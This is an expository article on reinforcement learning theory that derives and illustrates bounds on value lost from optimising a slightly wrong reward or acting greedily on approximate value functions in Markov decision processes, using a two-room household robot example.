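# How much value is lost by optimising a slightly wrong reward: uniform error bounds in Markov decision processes

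## Rewards, policies and value: the background

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers often can't write down the right reward function, so they fit one to data, and the fitted version is somewhat wrong. A uniform error bound uses the largest error anywhere in the learned reward to put a ceiling on the true value that the resulting behaviour can lose. The standard ceiling is 2ε/(1−γ), where ε is that largest error and γ is a discount factor.

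The reward deserves this attention because it defines the task. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the reward must indicate what the designer really wants accomplished. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game, so it should be rewarded only for winning. Chess has a clear criterion for winning, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving.

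In such cases engineers learn the reward. They can look for a reward under which demonstrated behaviour comes out best, or fit a function to ratings or to comparisons in which people pick the better of two outputs. The best-known example is ChatGPT, described in the lecture notes *Introduction*. OpenAI trained a reward model (a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores behaviour and stands in for the true reward) on human comparisons, and then optimised the language model against it. One practical reason for this approach, according to the notes, is that a reward signal, even a noisy one, is often much easier to get than an expert demonstration for every situation that might come up.

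### A robot in two rooms

The theory uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. For example, suppose a household robot works in a kitchen and a storeroom, and the state is the room it occupies. In the kitchen it can clean or leave. In the storeroom it can sort the shelves, restack them (take everything down and put it back up) or leave. Leaving takes it to the other room, and every other action keeps it where it is. Cleaning earns 0.5 per step, sorting 0.6, restacking 0.1 and leaving 0.

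Each of these actions has only one possible outcome. In general, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's chapter, for example, searching on a low battery sometimes runs the battery flat. The probabilities can depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If sorted shelves stayed sorted, for instance, "storeroom" would not be enough, and the state would also have to include how tidy the shelves were.

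A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. *MDP Basics*, from the same lecture notes as *Introduction*, treats a language model's distribution over next tokens (words or pieces of words) as a policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The discounted return is

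r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and J(π) denotes the expected return of π. Without discounting, a robot that cleans forever and a robot that sorts forever would both score infinity, and the comparison between them would be lost.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 the total is 100, so rewards between 0 and 1 give returns between 0 and 100. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000. Despite the name, rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry about 63 of the 100 units of weight, and it takes 459 steps to reach 99.

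The range from 0 to 1 is a convenience. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy and leaves their order alone, and rescaling multiplies all returns by the same factor. (It multiplies reward errors by that factor too, so an error of 0.01 means little until someone states the range.)

The discount factor can change which behaviour is best. Starting in the kitchen, the robot can clean forever, for a return of 0.5/(1−γ), or spend one step leaving and then sort forever, for a return of 0.6γ/(1−γ). Sorting has the higher return only if γ exceeds 5/6. At γ = 0.8 the returns are 2.5 for cleaning and 2.4 for sorting. At γ = 0.99 they are 50 and 59.4.

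### Values and greedy policies

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. The action-value function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following π after that. For a policy that picks one definite action π(s) in each state, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = R(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V^π(s′)

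with the sum running over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next. Sorting forever is worth 60, and the equation checks out: 0.6 + 0.99 × 60 = 60. For a policy that randomises, the right-hand side becomes an average over its actions.

An optimal policy π* has a value at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. They call the result "somewhat surprising". It isn't obvious, because the best policy for one starting state might have been a poor one for another. The robot has six policies of this kind, since it has two choices in the kitchen and three in the storeroom. The best of them from either room is "leave the kitchen, sort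 in the storeroom".

The values of an optimal policy, V*, solve a Bellman equation of their own:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The quantity in brackets is Q*(s,a). For the robot, V* is 59.4 in the kitchen and 60 in the storeroom. In the kitchen, Q* is 59.4 for leaving and 59.306 for cleaning. The gap of 0.094 is the value lost by cleaning once and acting optimally afterwards. A robot that makes the same mistake at every step loses a hundred times as much, 9.4.

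A greedy policy picks, in each state, the action that maximises the bracket for a given value function, breaking ties arbitrarily. A policy that is greedy with respect to V* is optimal, but one that is greedy with respect to an approximation of V* may not be. Suppose we estimate the value of both rooms at 60, which is 0.6 too high for the kitchen and exactly right for the storeroom. In the kitchen, cleaning would then score 0.5 + 59.4 = 59.9 and leaving would score 59.4, so the greedy robot would never leave.

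### Two ways to measure a wrong reward

The true reward R determines which outcomes count as good or bad, and the algorithm optimises a learned reward R̂. Suppose engineers fitted R̂ to people's ratings of the robot's behaviour, and the raters saw restacking in one of every hundred examples.

| Room and action | True reward R | Learned reward R̂ | Absolute error | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
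| Kitchen, clean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 39% |
| Kitchen, leave | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Storeroom, sort | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 40% |
| Storeroom, restack | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1% |
| Storeroom, leave | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% |

The uniform error, or sup-norm error, is the largest absolute difference over all inputs. Here it is 0.80. The average error is the expected absolute difference under a stated distribution of inputs. Under the data distribution, it is 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.01. A robot that optimised the learned reward would restack shelves forever and earn a true return of 10 in a storeroom where sorting would have earned 60.

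An average error is defined only relative to a distribution over inputs. If restacking made up a fifth of the inputs, the average would rise to at least 0.16 while the uniform error stayed at 0.80. Training normally reduces an average error. *Approximate Planning*, a later chapter of the notes that include *MDP Basics*, fits the reward by least squares, minimising the sum of squared errors over recorded steps. But it uses the uniform error, written ‖R̂ − R‖∞, when it analyses the value lost by using a wrong reward.

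The switch has a mathematical reason. Take two candidate value functions and put each through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for V*. Neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can widen the largest gap between the two. The discount then multiplies that gap by γ, so the new gap is at most γ times the old one. Repeating the operation therefore drives any two candidates together, which is why the equation has exactly one solution. *The Fundamental Theorem* describes the max-norm, another name for the sup-norm, as well suited to these operations. An average over a fixed data distribution is less reliable, because a step of the process can move all the weight onto inputs where the two functions differ most.

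### Value loss and where a policy spends its time

Let π̂ be an optimal policy for R̂. Value loss, or regret, is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in use, both measured under the true reward R. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, define it state by state, as V*(s) minus the value at s of the policy in use. Other papers average over starting states and write J(π*) − J(π̂). The two measures can differ considerably. For example, a robot that cleans whenever it is in the kitchen and sorts whenever it is in the storeroom loses 9.4 if it starts in the kitchen and nothing if it starts in the storeroom, but its average loss is 4.7 if each room is equally likely to be the start. A bound that holds in every state also holds for every distribution over starting states, so the state-by-state bound is stronger.

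One more definition connects errors in rewards to losses in value. The occupancy distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends at each state and action:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) × Σ γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. There is a concrete way to picture it: let the process halt after each step with probability 1−γ, and d^π(s,a) is the chance that the last thing to happen before the halt was action a in state s.

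Cevher (2025), in *Linear Programming*, derives the return from this distribution in a few lines. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all states and actions, of R(s,a) times the probability of being at s and taking a at that step. The return adds these up over t with weights γᵗ. Rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite total, so the order of the two sums can change. Collecting everything that multiplies a given R(s,a) leaves exactly d^π(s,a)/(1−γ), and so

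J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σ d^π(s,a) R(s,a)

with the sum over all states and actions. The return is the average reward under the occupancy distribution times the effective horizon. When the robot starts in the kitchen and follows π*, it has an occupancy of 0.01 on leaving the kitchen and 0.99 on sorting. Its average reward is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, and a hundred times that is 59.4, as before. (*Approximate Planning* and *The Fundamental Theorem* omit the factor 1−γ, so their weights add up to 1/(1−γ) and the horizon disappears from the formula.)

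Once a policy is fixed, only the starting state and the transition probabilities determine how often it visits each state, so replacing R with R̂ does not change d^π. The learned reward can therefore do harm only through the choice of policy.

Now suppose that R̂ is within ε of R at every state and action, with no single large mistake like the one in the table, and that π̂ is exactly the best policy for R̂. How much true value do we lose by following π̂?

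For the robot, ε = 0.01 is harmless. Under any R̂ with this error, cleaning forever is worth at most 51 and leaving to sort is worth at least 58.4, so π̂ and π* are the same policy. With ε = 0.05, the two policies can differ. The learned reward might assign 0.55 to both cleaning and sorting. Since leaving takes a step that earns nothing, the robot would then stay in the kitchen and lose 9.4 of a possible 59.4, about a sixth of the value. These figures come from checking a few policies by hand, which is impractical in an MDP of realistic size, where the true reward is also unknown. Such cases need an upper bound on J(π*) − J(π̂) that depends only on ε and γ.

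## The bound for a reward that is wrong by at most ε everywhere

The ceiling is 2ε/(1−γ), and proving it takes little more than the occupancy formula for the return. Write Ĵ(π) for the expected discounted return of π counted in the learned reward, and keep J(π) for its true return. The transition probabilities are the same in both. (If the model of the transitions is wrong as well, the simulation lemma adds a term for that.)

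### The proof

Take any fixed policy π. Replacing R with R̂ leaves its occupancy distribution as it was, so the two returns differ by

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σ d^π(s,a) × [R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)]

The sum is an average of errors, and an average can't be larger than the largest error. So the return of π changes by at most ε/(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the return changes by at most 1, and the maximum possible return is 100.

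The next step is just the definition of π̂. No policy has a higher learned return, so Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most 0.

To finish, take a detour through the learned returns:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most 0. Each of the outer brackets keeps the policy fixed and changes only the reward, so neither exceeds ε/(1−γ). Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

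With the same numbers as before, the loss is at most 2 out of a maximum value of 100. The bound has a factor of 2 because R̂ can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen policy at the same time. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, by Lobel and Parr, uses the same three brackets for the harder problem in which the transitions may also be wrong.

In the household robot example, ε = 0.05 and the learned reward was 0.55 for both cleaning and sorting, so the robot stayed in the kitchen. The policy "leave, then sort" is truly worth 59.4 but has a learned return of 54.45, so undervaluing it contributes 4.95 to the loss. Cleaning forever is truly worth 50 but has a learned return of 55, so overvaluing it contributes 5. The middle bracket is the difference between the two learned returns, 54.45 − 55 = −0.55. The three brackets sum to 9.4, which matches the loss found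 earlier by hand and is below the bound of 10.

The proof works for any start state from which π̂ is optimal for R̂. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes policies that are optimal for one starting distribution from uniformly optimal policies, which are optimal for every starting distribution. A policy of the first kind can behave arbitrarily badly in states it never reaches. For example, if a robot always starts in the kitchen and never enters the storeroom, its policy could specify any behaviour for the storeroom, and the bound might not hold if the robot started there. Most standard algorithms return uniformly optimal policies, for which the bound holds from every start state.

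Real optimisers also stop short of the optimum. If the learned return of π̂ is within η of the highest possible, the middle bracket is at most η, and the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ) + η. Here η is in units of return, not reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a policy that earns 0.01 less per step than it could under R̂ has η = 1, which raises the bound from 2 to 3.

### A loss that reaches the bound

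No bound smaller than 2ε/(1−γ) is possible if ε and γ are all we know. Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The true rewards are 2ε and 0, and R̂ assigns ε to both, so each error is exactly ε. The actions tie under R̂, so always taking the action with true reward 0 counts as optimal. This policy loses 2ε at every step compared with always taking the other action, for a total discounted loss of 2ε/(1−γ).

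With ε = 0.01, the true rewards are 0.02 and 0, and the loss is 2. (The best policy in this particular MDP is worth only 2, so the robot loses all of it.)

The loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound even without a tie, when the learned reward has a unique optimal policy. If we lower both the true and the learned reward of the better action by a small amount δ, the errors stay at ε, the worse action now has the strictly higher learned reward, and the loss is (2ε−δ)/(1−γ).

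### Two sharper versions

Knowing a little more about the errors, or about the policies, does improve the bound.

Suppose raters score everything between 0.19 and 0.21 too high. The uniform error is 0.21, so the standard bound is 42 when γ = 0.99. But adding a constant to every reward does not change π̂, so we can subtract 0.2 from R̂, which reduces the uniform error to 0.01 and the bound to 2.

The same trick works in general. The best constant to subtract is the midpoint between the largest and the smallest value of R̂ − R, counting underestimates as negative. This leaves a uniform error of half the distance between them, and so

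J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (max error − min error)/(1−γ)

The sharper bound is never worse than the standard one, and it applies even if the constant is unknown. For example, in the table where R̂ overrated restacking by 0.80, the errors ran from 0 to 0.80. The actual loss was 50, compared with a sharper bound of 80 and a standard bound of 160, which is more than any policy could lose.

The other improvement comes from how much the two policies overlap. Drop the middle bracket and write what remains with the occupancy formula:

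J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × Σ [d^π̂(s,a) − d^π*(s,a)] × [R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)]

Wherever the two policies spend the same share of their time, the error cancels. What is left depends on the total variation distance between the occupancy distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the policies have no state and action in common. Call it TV. Since each error is at most ε,

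J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ) × TV

For example, a robot that leaves the kitchen at once and one that cleans for a single step before leaving have occupancy distributions only 0.01 apart. The delay lowers the true value by 0.094. With ε = 0.01, the standard bound of 2 is too loose to rule out R̂ ranking the delay higher, but the sharper bound of 0.02 rules it out.

In the one-state example, the policies never take the same action, so TV is 1 and the sharper bound is no improvement. It is also awkward to use when one of the policies is π*, because we don't know how often π* visits each state-action pair.

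### Comparing any two policies

That difficulty goes away if we compare π̂ with a policy we already have. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study reward functions inferred from behaviour, and they prove a version of the bound in which neither policy has to be optimal for anything. Take any two policies π₁ and π₂. If the learned return of π₂ is at least as high as that of π₁, then

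J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

The proof is the same as above, with π₁ in place of π* and π₂ in place of π̂, because bounding the middle bracket requires only Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁).

Engineers usually start with a working policy, train it against R̂ for a while and stop when the learned return looks good enough. They have no reason to think they have found π̂. But if the learned return went up, the true return can't have fallen by more than 2ε/(1−γ), whenever they stopped.

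Keeping the middle bracket gives a more useful bound. If training raises the learned return by G, the true return changes by at least G − 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, any learned gain above 2 guarantees a true improvement. When the robot switches from cleaning to sorting, the true gain is 9.4, so the learned gain is at least 7.4, and an engineer who saw only the learned returns could be sure that the switch was an improvement. A learned gain of 1.5 would not guarantee one. Because both policies are now available for inspection, the engineer can also estimate TV and multiply the threshold of 2 by it.

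### Other horizons

Other ways of adding up rewards only replace the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), with a different total weight.

| How the rewards add up | Highest possible return | Largest loss | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single choice | 1 | 2ε | 0.02 |
| H steps, no discounting | H | 2εH | 2 when H = 100 |
| Endless steps, discounted | 1/(1−γ) | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 when γ = 0.99 |
| Long-run average per step | 1 | 2ε | 0.02 |
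| Endless steps, no discounting | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If we treat each possible answer as an action, a language model that writes a whole answer and receives one score for it makes a single choice. The bound then does not depend on a horizon, and the answer with the highest R̂ has a true reward at most 2ε below that of the best available answer. For a long-run average, the long-run share of time that a policy spends at each state and action replaces the occupancy distribution. In every row with a finite bound, the largest loss is 2ε times the highest possible return, or 2% of that return when ε = 0.01.

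When rewards are summed over infinitely many steps without discounting, the loss has no bound. In the one-state example, the robot falls another 2ε behind at every step.

The 2εH bound requires H to be a deadline that the agent can't postpone. If a task ends only when the agent finishes it, the task's usual length can't be used for H, because optimising the learned reward R̂ can change that length. Suppose the true reward for waiting is −0.005 per step and R̂ gives +0.005. The error is only 0.01, but without discounting the best plan under R̂ is to wait forever, and the true total reward falls without limit.

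### The worst case over all the rewards that fit

So far R has been one fixed, unknown function. We can also consider all reward functions within ε of R̂ at every state and action, a set called the ε-ball around R̂, and ask which policy does best if the true reward is the least favourable one in the set. The answer is still π̂, though one might expect a more cautious policy.

It isn't. The true return of a policy can fall below its learned return by at most ε/(1−γ), and it falls by exactly that much if every true reward is ε lower than the learned one. So for every policy,

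worst-case return = Ĵ(π) − ε/(1−γ)

The amount subtracted is the same for all policies. Whichever policy has the highest learned return therefore has the highest worst-case return too, and π̂ is already the best choice by this standard. Under this kind of uncertainty, caution gains nothing in the worst case. (If we also know that true rewards can't be negative, the argument needs every learned reward to be at least ε.)

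This depends heavily on the shape of the set. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work out the worst case for other shapes. They prove that uncertainty about the reward has the same effect as subtracting a penalty in each state. For a ball, the penalty is the radius times a measure of the size of the policy's action probabilities. If the ball limits the sum of squared errors in each state, the measure is Euclidean length, which is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that splits evenly between two actions. The penalty is smaller for a policy that spreads its choices because the limit on the sum prevents all the errors from being large at once. For the ε-ball, the measure is the sum of the probabilities, which is 1 for every policy and gives the constant in the formula above.

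Caution also matters when some rewards are better known than others. In the storeroom example, R̂ gives 0.60 for sorting and 0.90 for restacking. Suppose engineers know that the sorting figure is accurate to within 0.01 but the restacking figure only to within 0.80. In the worst case sorting earns 0.59 and restacking earns 0.10, so the cautious robot sorts, while a robot that maximises R̂ restacks. This conflict arises only when the error bounds differ. A single ε would have to be 0.80 to cover both rewards, and restacking would then be better in the worst case too. Xu and Mannor study the conflict between performance under the estimated reward and performance in the worst case, and give a method that finds every policy for which neither can improve without making the other worse.

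### Minimax regret

π̂ is not always the best choice when the worst case is measured by regret instead of return. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that ranking policies by worst-case return leads to conservative behaviour, because the worst case may be a reward under which every policy does badly. They instead rank policies by maximum regret, which is a policy's largest value loss under any reward in the set. The minimax-regret policy has the smallest maximum regret.

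In the one-state example with the tie, R̂ assigns ε to both actions, so each true reward could be anything from 0 to 2ε. A robot that always takes the same action might have picked the one worth 0 while the other is worth 2ε, so its maximum regret is 2ε/(1−γ). If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at every step, it takes the better action half the time on average, and its maximum expected regret is ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, randomising reduces the largest possible expected loss from 2 to 1. Alternating between the actions does nearly as well, with a maximum loss of about 1.005, but requires the robot to remember its last action.

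This is consistent with the previous result. The coin-tossing robot and the stubborn one have the same worst-case return, 0, because both actions might be worthless. In that case, both robots have zero regret.

Randomising also helps when the learned reward of one action exceeds that of the other by g, as long as g is less than 2ε. The best mixture then takes the higher-scoring action with probability 1/2 + g/(4ε). With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.01, that probability is 0.75 and the maximum regret is 0.75, compared with 1 for always taking the higher-scoring action. Once g reaches 2ε, no reward in the set makes the other action better, so there is no reason to randomise. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) has the same pattern for a one-off choice between a treatment and a control, where randomising is best exactly when the possible effects of the treatment lie on both sides of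 zero.

For longer problems, the overlap between policies comes back in. Over the ε-ball, the most by which some other policy π′ could turn out to beat π is

Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) + 2ε/(1−γ) × TV

where TV is the distance between their occupancy distributions. The least favourable reward is R̂ + ε wherever π′ spends more time than π, and R̂ − ε wherever it spends less. Taking the largest value over all π′ gives the maximum regret of π. For π̂ the difference in learned returns is never positive, so its maximum regret can't exceed 2ε/(1−γ). It can be much lower if every policy that behaves very differently also scores much worse.

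A minimax-regret policy is harder to compute than π̂, which only requires solving one ordinary MDP. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a 2009 result that finding a minimax-regret policy for a general set of rewards is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. The paper's method lists every policy that is optimal for at least one possible reward. In random MDPs with 64 states and eight dimensions of reward uncertainty, there were about 6,100 such policies on average, and listing them took about 22 hours. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the single best deterministic policy is also NP-hard, given a finite list of possible MDPs that may differ in transitions as well as rewards.

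Maximum regret is still useful for deciding which rewards to pin down. Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, gave each of the 50 rewards an interval of possible values, and simulated a user who could say whether a reward was above or below a threshold. Their best method chose questions about uncertain rewards for states and actions often visited by the minimax-regret policy or by the policy that could outperform it by the most. On average, it reduced maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions. The resulting policy was provably optimal, even though the intervals still had 68% of their original total length and the user had answered no questions about most of the rewards. These were tiny problems with known transitions and a user who never made mistakes. But the largest possible reward error probably hardly changed while the regret fell to zero,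 so a small ε everywhere is sufficient but not necessary for a small loss.

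## Bounds for approximate value functions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much each state is worth and then act greedily on the estimates. Such an algorithm can lose value even when the reward is exactly right, because its estimates differ from V*. Here V̂ is the estimated value function, and ε is for now its uniform error, the largest difference between V̂ and V* in any state.

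An error of 0.01 is much smaller for a value than for a reward, relative to their ranges, because a value is the discounted total of rewards over all future steps. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so an error of 0.01 is 1% of the reward range but only 0.01% of the value range.

Small errors in value can still cause a large loss. The household robot loses only 0.094 by cleaning the kitchen once. Suppose V̂ is 0.0475 too high for the kitchen and 0.0475 too low for the storeroom. Cleaning then scores slightly higher than leaving at every step, so the greedy robot never leaves and loses 9.4. An error of about 0.047 in the rewards can cause the same loss, but that is 4.7% of the reward range, while the error in V̂ is a share of the value range roughly a hundred times smaller.

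### The worst-state argument

In the early 1990s, most of the theory assumed that an algorithm stored a separate value for every state in a table. Practitioners with large problems were already using neural networks and other approximations, and Singh and Yee asked whether small errors in these could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. A result in Bertsekas's 1987 textbook on dynamic programming implied that they could not, because the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). Singh and Yee tightened this to

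V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ) for every state s

where π is greedy with respect to V̂. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the improvement is only from 2 to 1.98. It matters more when γ is small. At γ = 0, for instance, only the immediate reward counts, so a wrong estimate of the future can do no harm, and the tighter bound is 0.

The proof looks at the state where the greedy policy loses most. Call that state z and its loss L(z). Let a be an optimal action in z, and let b be the action that the greedy policy takes. Since the policy is greedy, b must score at least as well as a under V̂:

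R(z,a) + γ Σ P(s′|z,a) V̂(s′) ≤ R(z,b) + γ Σ P(s′|z,b) V̂(s′)

If we replace V̂ with V*, each side changes by at most γε. The left side becomes V*(z) and the right side becomes Q*(z,b), so

V*(z) − Q*(z,b) ≤ 2γε

This is the cost of taking b once and acting optimally from then on. But the greedy policy may go on making mistakes, and the later ones add γ times the average loss in the states that follow b. None of those losses can exceed L(z), because z is the worst state. Therefore

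L(z) ≤ 2γε + γL(z)

and rearranging gives L(z) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

The argument uses only one property of averages, which is that changing every next state's value by at most some amount changes the average by at most that amount. Many risk measures, which can give bad outcomes extra weight, have the same property. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) obtains the same constant for them. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extends the analysis to tasks where performance is judged by the worst possible outcome.

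Singh and Yee give two more versions of the bound. Algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the action values Q* instead of V*, because choosing the action with the highest Q̂ requires no knowledge of the rewards or transitions. If Q̂ is within ε of Q* everywhere, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). The numerator lacks the γ found in the bound for V̂ because an error in Q̂ changes an action's score by its full amount, while an error in V̂ affects the value of the next state, which is discounted by γ.

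If a greedy policy uses a value function V̂ that is off by up to ε and rewards that are off by up to α, its score for each action can be off by up to γε + α. The value lost is then at most (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, this bound is 3.98.

These bounds look almost the same as the direct bound for a wrong reward, but they no longer do if we measure the errors as fractions of the range.

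| What is approximate | Largest loss | Error of 0.01 | Error of 1% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, from 0 to 1 | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 | 2 |
| State values, from 0 to 100 | 2γε/(1−γ) | 1.98 | 198 |
| Action values, from 0 to 100 | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 | 200 |

No policy can lose more than 100 in this setting, so knowing that the values are accurate to within 1% of their range gives no further guarantee about the policy's loss.

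### Two states that reach the bound

Two states are enough to reach the bound for V̂, although the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) suggest that it is probably loose, and in many problems it is. Suppose the second state is absorbing, so the process never leaves it, and earns 0 forever. In the first state, staying earns −2γε and leaving for the second state earns 0. Both optimal values are 0. Let V̂ be +ε in the first state and −ε in the second. Staying then scores −2γε + γε = −γε, and leaving also scores −γε. Because of this tie, a greedy policy can stay forever and lose 2γε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it loses 0.0198 per step, for a total discounted loss of 1.98.

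The robot that cleaned forever lost 9.4, almost the full 9.405 that the bound allows for its value error of 0.0475.

The robot would have lost nothing if the error had been slightly smaller. The greedy policy is optimal if the best action in every state beats all the others by more than 2γε in Q*. The robot's smallest margin is the 0.094 between leaving the kitchen and cleaning it, so any V̂ with an error below 0.047 gives the optimal policy. At ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98 but the true loss is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the choice is between keeping something and replacing it. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to its estimates, finds the optimal policy there at the second step, long before the estimates are close to correct.

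In problems with continuous actions, there may be no margin, since some other action is always almost as good. The loss can still be small if the value changes smoothly with the action, because a small deviation from the best action then lowers the value very little. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves that under certain stability conditions, and for estimates already close to correct, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Halving a small error would then cut the loss by about three quarters instead of half.

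### Why chaining the bounds is wasteful

A wrong reward leads to wrong values, so we could try to derive the reward bound from Singh and Yee's results. If R̂ is within ε of R, the return of every policy changes by at most ε/(1−γ), and so do the optimal values. The policy π̂ is greedy with respect to these shifted values and the learned reward. We can therefore take the bound for errors in both and insert a value error of ε/(1−γ) and a reward error of ε:

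[2γ × ε/(1−γ) + 2ε]/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ)²

In the running setting this is 200, twice the highest possible return. The direct proof gives 2.

Both calculations are valid, but the chained one counts the same errors many times. The estimated value of a state already includes the reward errors at all later steps. The worst-state argument adds the whole error in that estimate at the first step, the whole error in the next estimate at the second step, and so on, so a reward error 50 steps into the future enters the total 51 times. The sum 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ)², which produces the second horizon factor. In the direct proof, each step's error enters only once for each of the two policies.

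Chaining uses only the size of the value error. But the optimal values for R̂ must also satisfy the Bellman equation for R̂, so they can't be arbitrary numbers within ε/(1−γ) of V*. If we scale up the two-state example so that the value errors are 1, the estimates are +1 and −1, staying earns −1.98 per step, and the greedy policy can lose 198. A reward error of 0.01 could not have produced these estimates. For the first state to have an optimal learned value of +1, the learned reward would have to be either 0.01 for staying or 1.99 for leaving. Either one differs from the true reward by 1.99, which is 199 times the permitted error.

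Value errors from a wrong reward also tend to cancel. When the learned reward gave 0.55 for both cleaning and sorting, the robot's learned values were 55 in both rooms, while the true values were 59.4 and 60. The estimates were too low by 4.4 and 5, but the error in a comparison between the rooms is only the difference, 0.6. For the reward error of 0.05 in this example, chaining gives a bound of 1,000 and the direct proof gives 10.

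### A bound that needs no knowledge of V*

Computing the ε in Singh and Yee's bounds requires knowing V*, in which case no estimate is needed. Singh and Yee credit Williams and Baird with pointing out this practical drawback.

The Bellman residual δ avoids this problem. Substituting V̂ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for V* gives a new value for each state, and δ is the largest absolute difference between the new and old values. It is zero only when V̂ = V*. Calculating δ requires the true rewards and transition probabilities, but not the optimal values.

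Singh and Yee take the inequality ε ≤ δ/(1−γ) from Porteus's 1971 paper *Some Bounds for Discounted Sequential Decision Processes*. Applying the Bellman equation once to V̂ gives values within γε of V* and changes no value by more than δ. Therefore ε ≤ γε + δ, which rearranges to the inequality. Substituting δ/(1−γ) for ε in the loss bound for V̂ gives a loss of at most 2γδ/(1−γ)², which is 198 when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

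Williams and Baird found a much better bound in 1993. As *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) states it,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ)

For the same residual, this is 1.98.

The direct reward bound shows why the extra horizon factor was unnecessary. Subtracting the change recorded in each state from the true reward of every action there gives an altered reward for which V̂ solves the Bellman equation exactly. The rewards of all actions in a state shift equally, so the greedy policy stays the same and is optimal for the altered reward. Since that reward is within δ of the true one, the policy loses at most 2δ/(1−γ). The greedy policy and π* start in the same state, where the alteration is the same for both, so the errors at the first step cancel and the bound tightens to 2γδ/(1−γ).

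The two-state example reaches this bound too. Staying still earns −0.0198, but the estimates are now −0.98 and −1. Staying and leaving both score −0.99, so each estimate changes by 0.01, which is the residual. A policy that stays loses 1.98. The value errors are close to 1, so Singh and Yee's bound would be 198. The residual gives a much tighter bound here because the two estimates are wrong in the same direction and by nearly the same amount.

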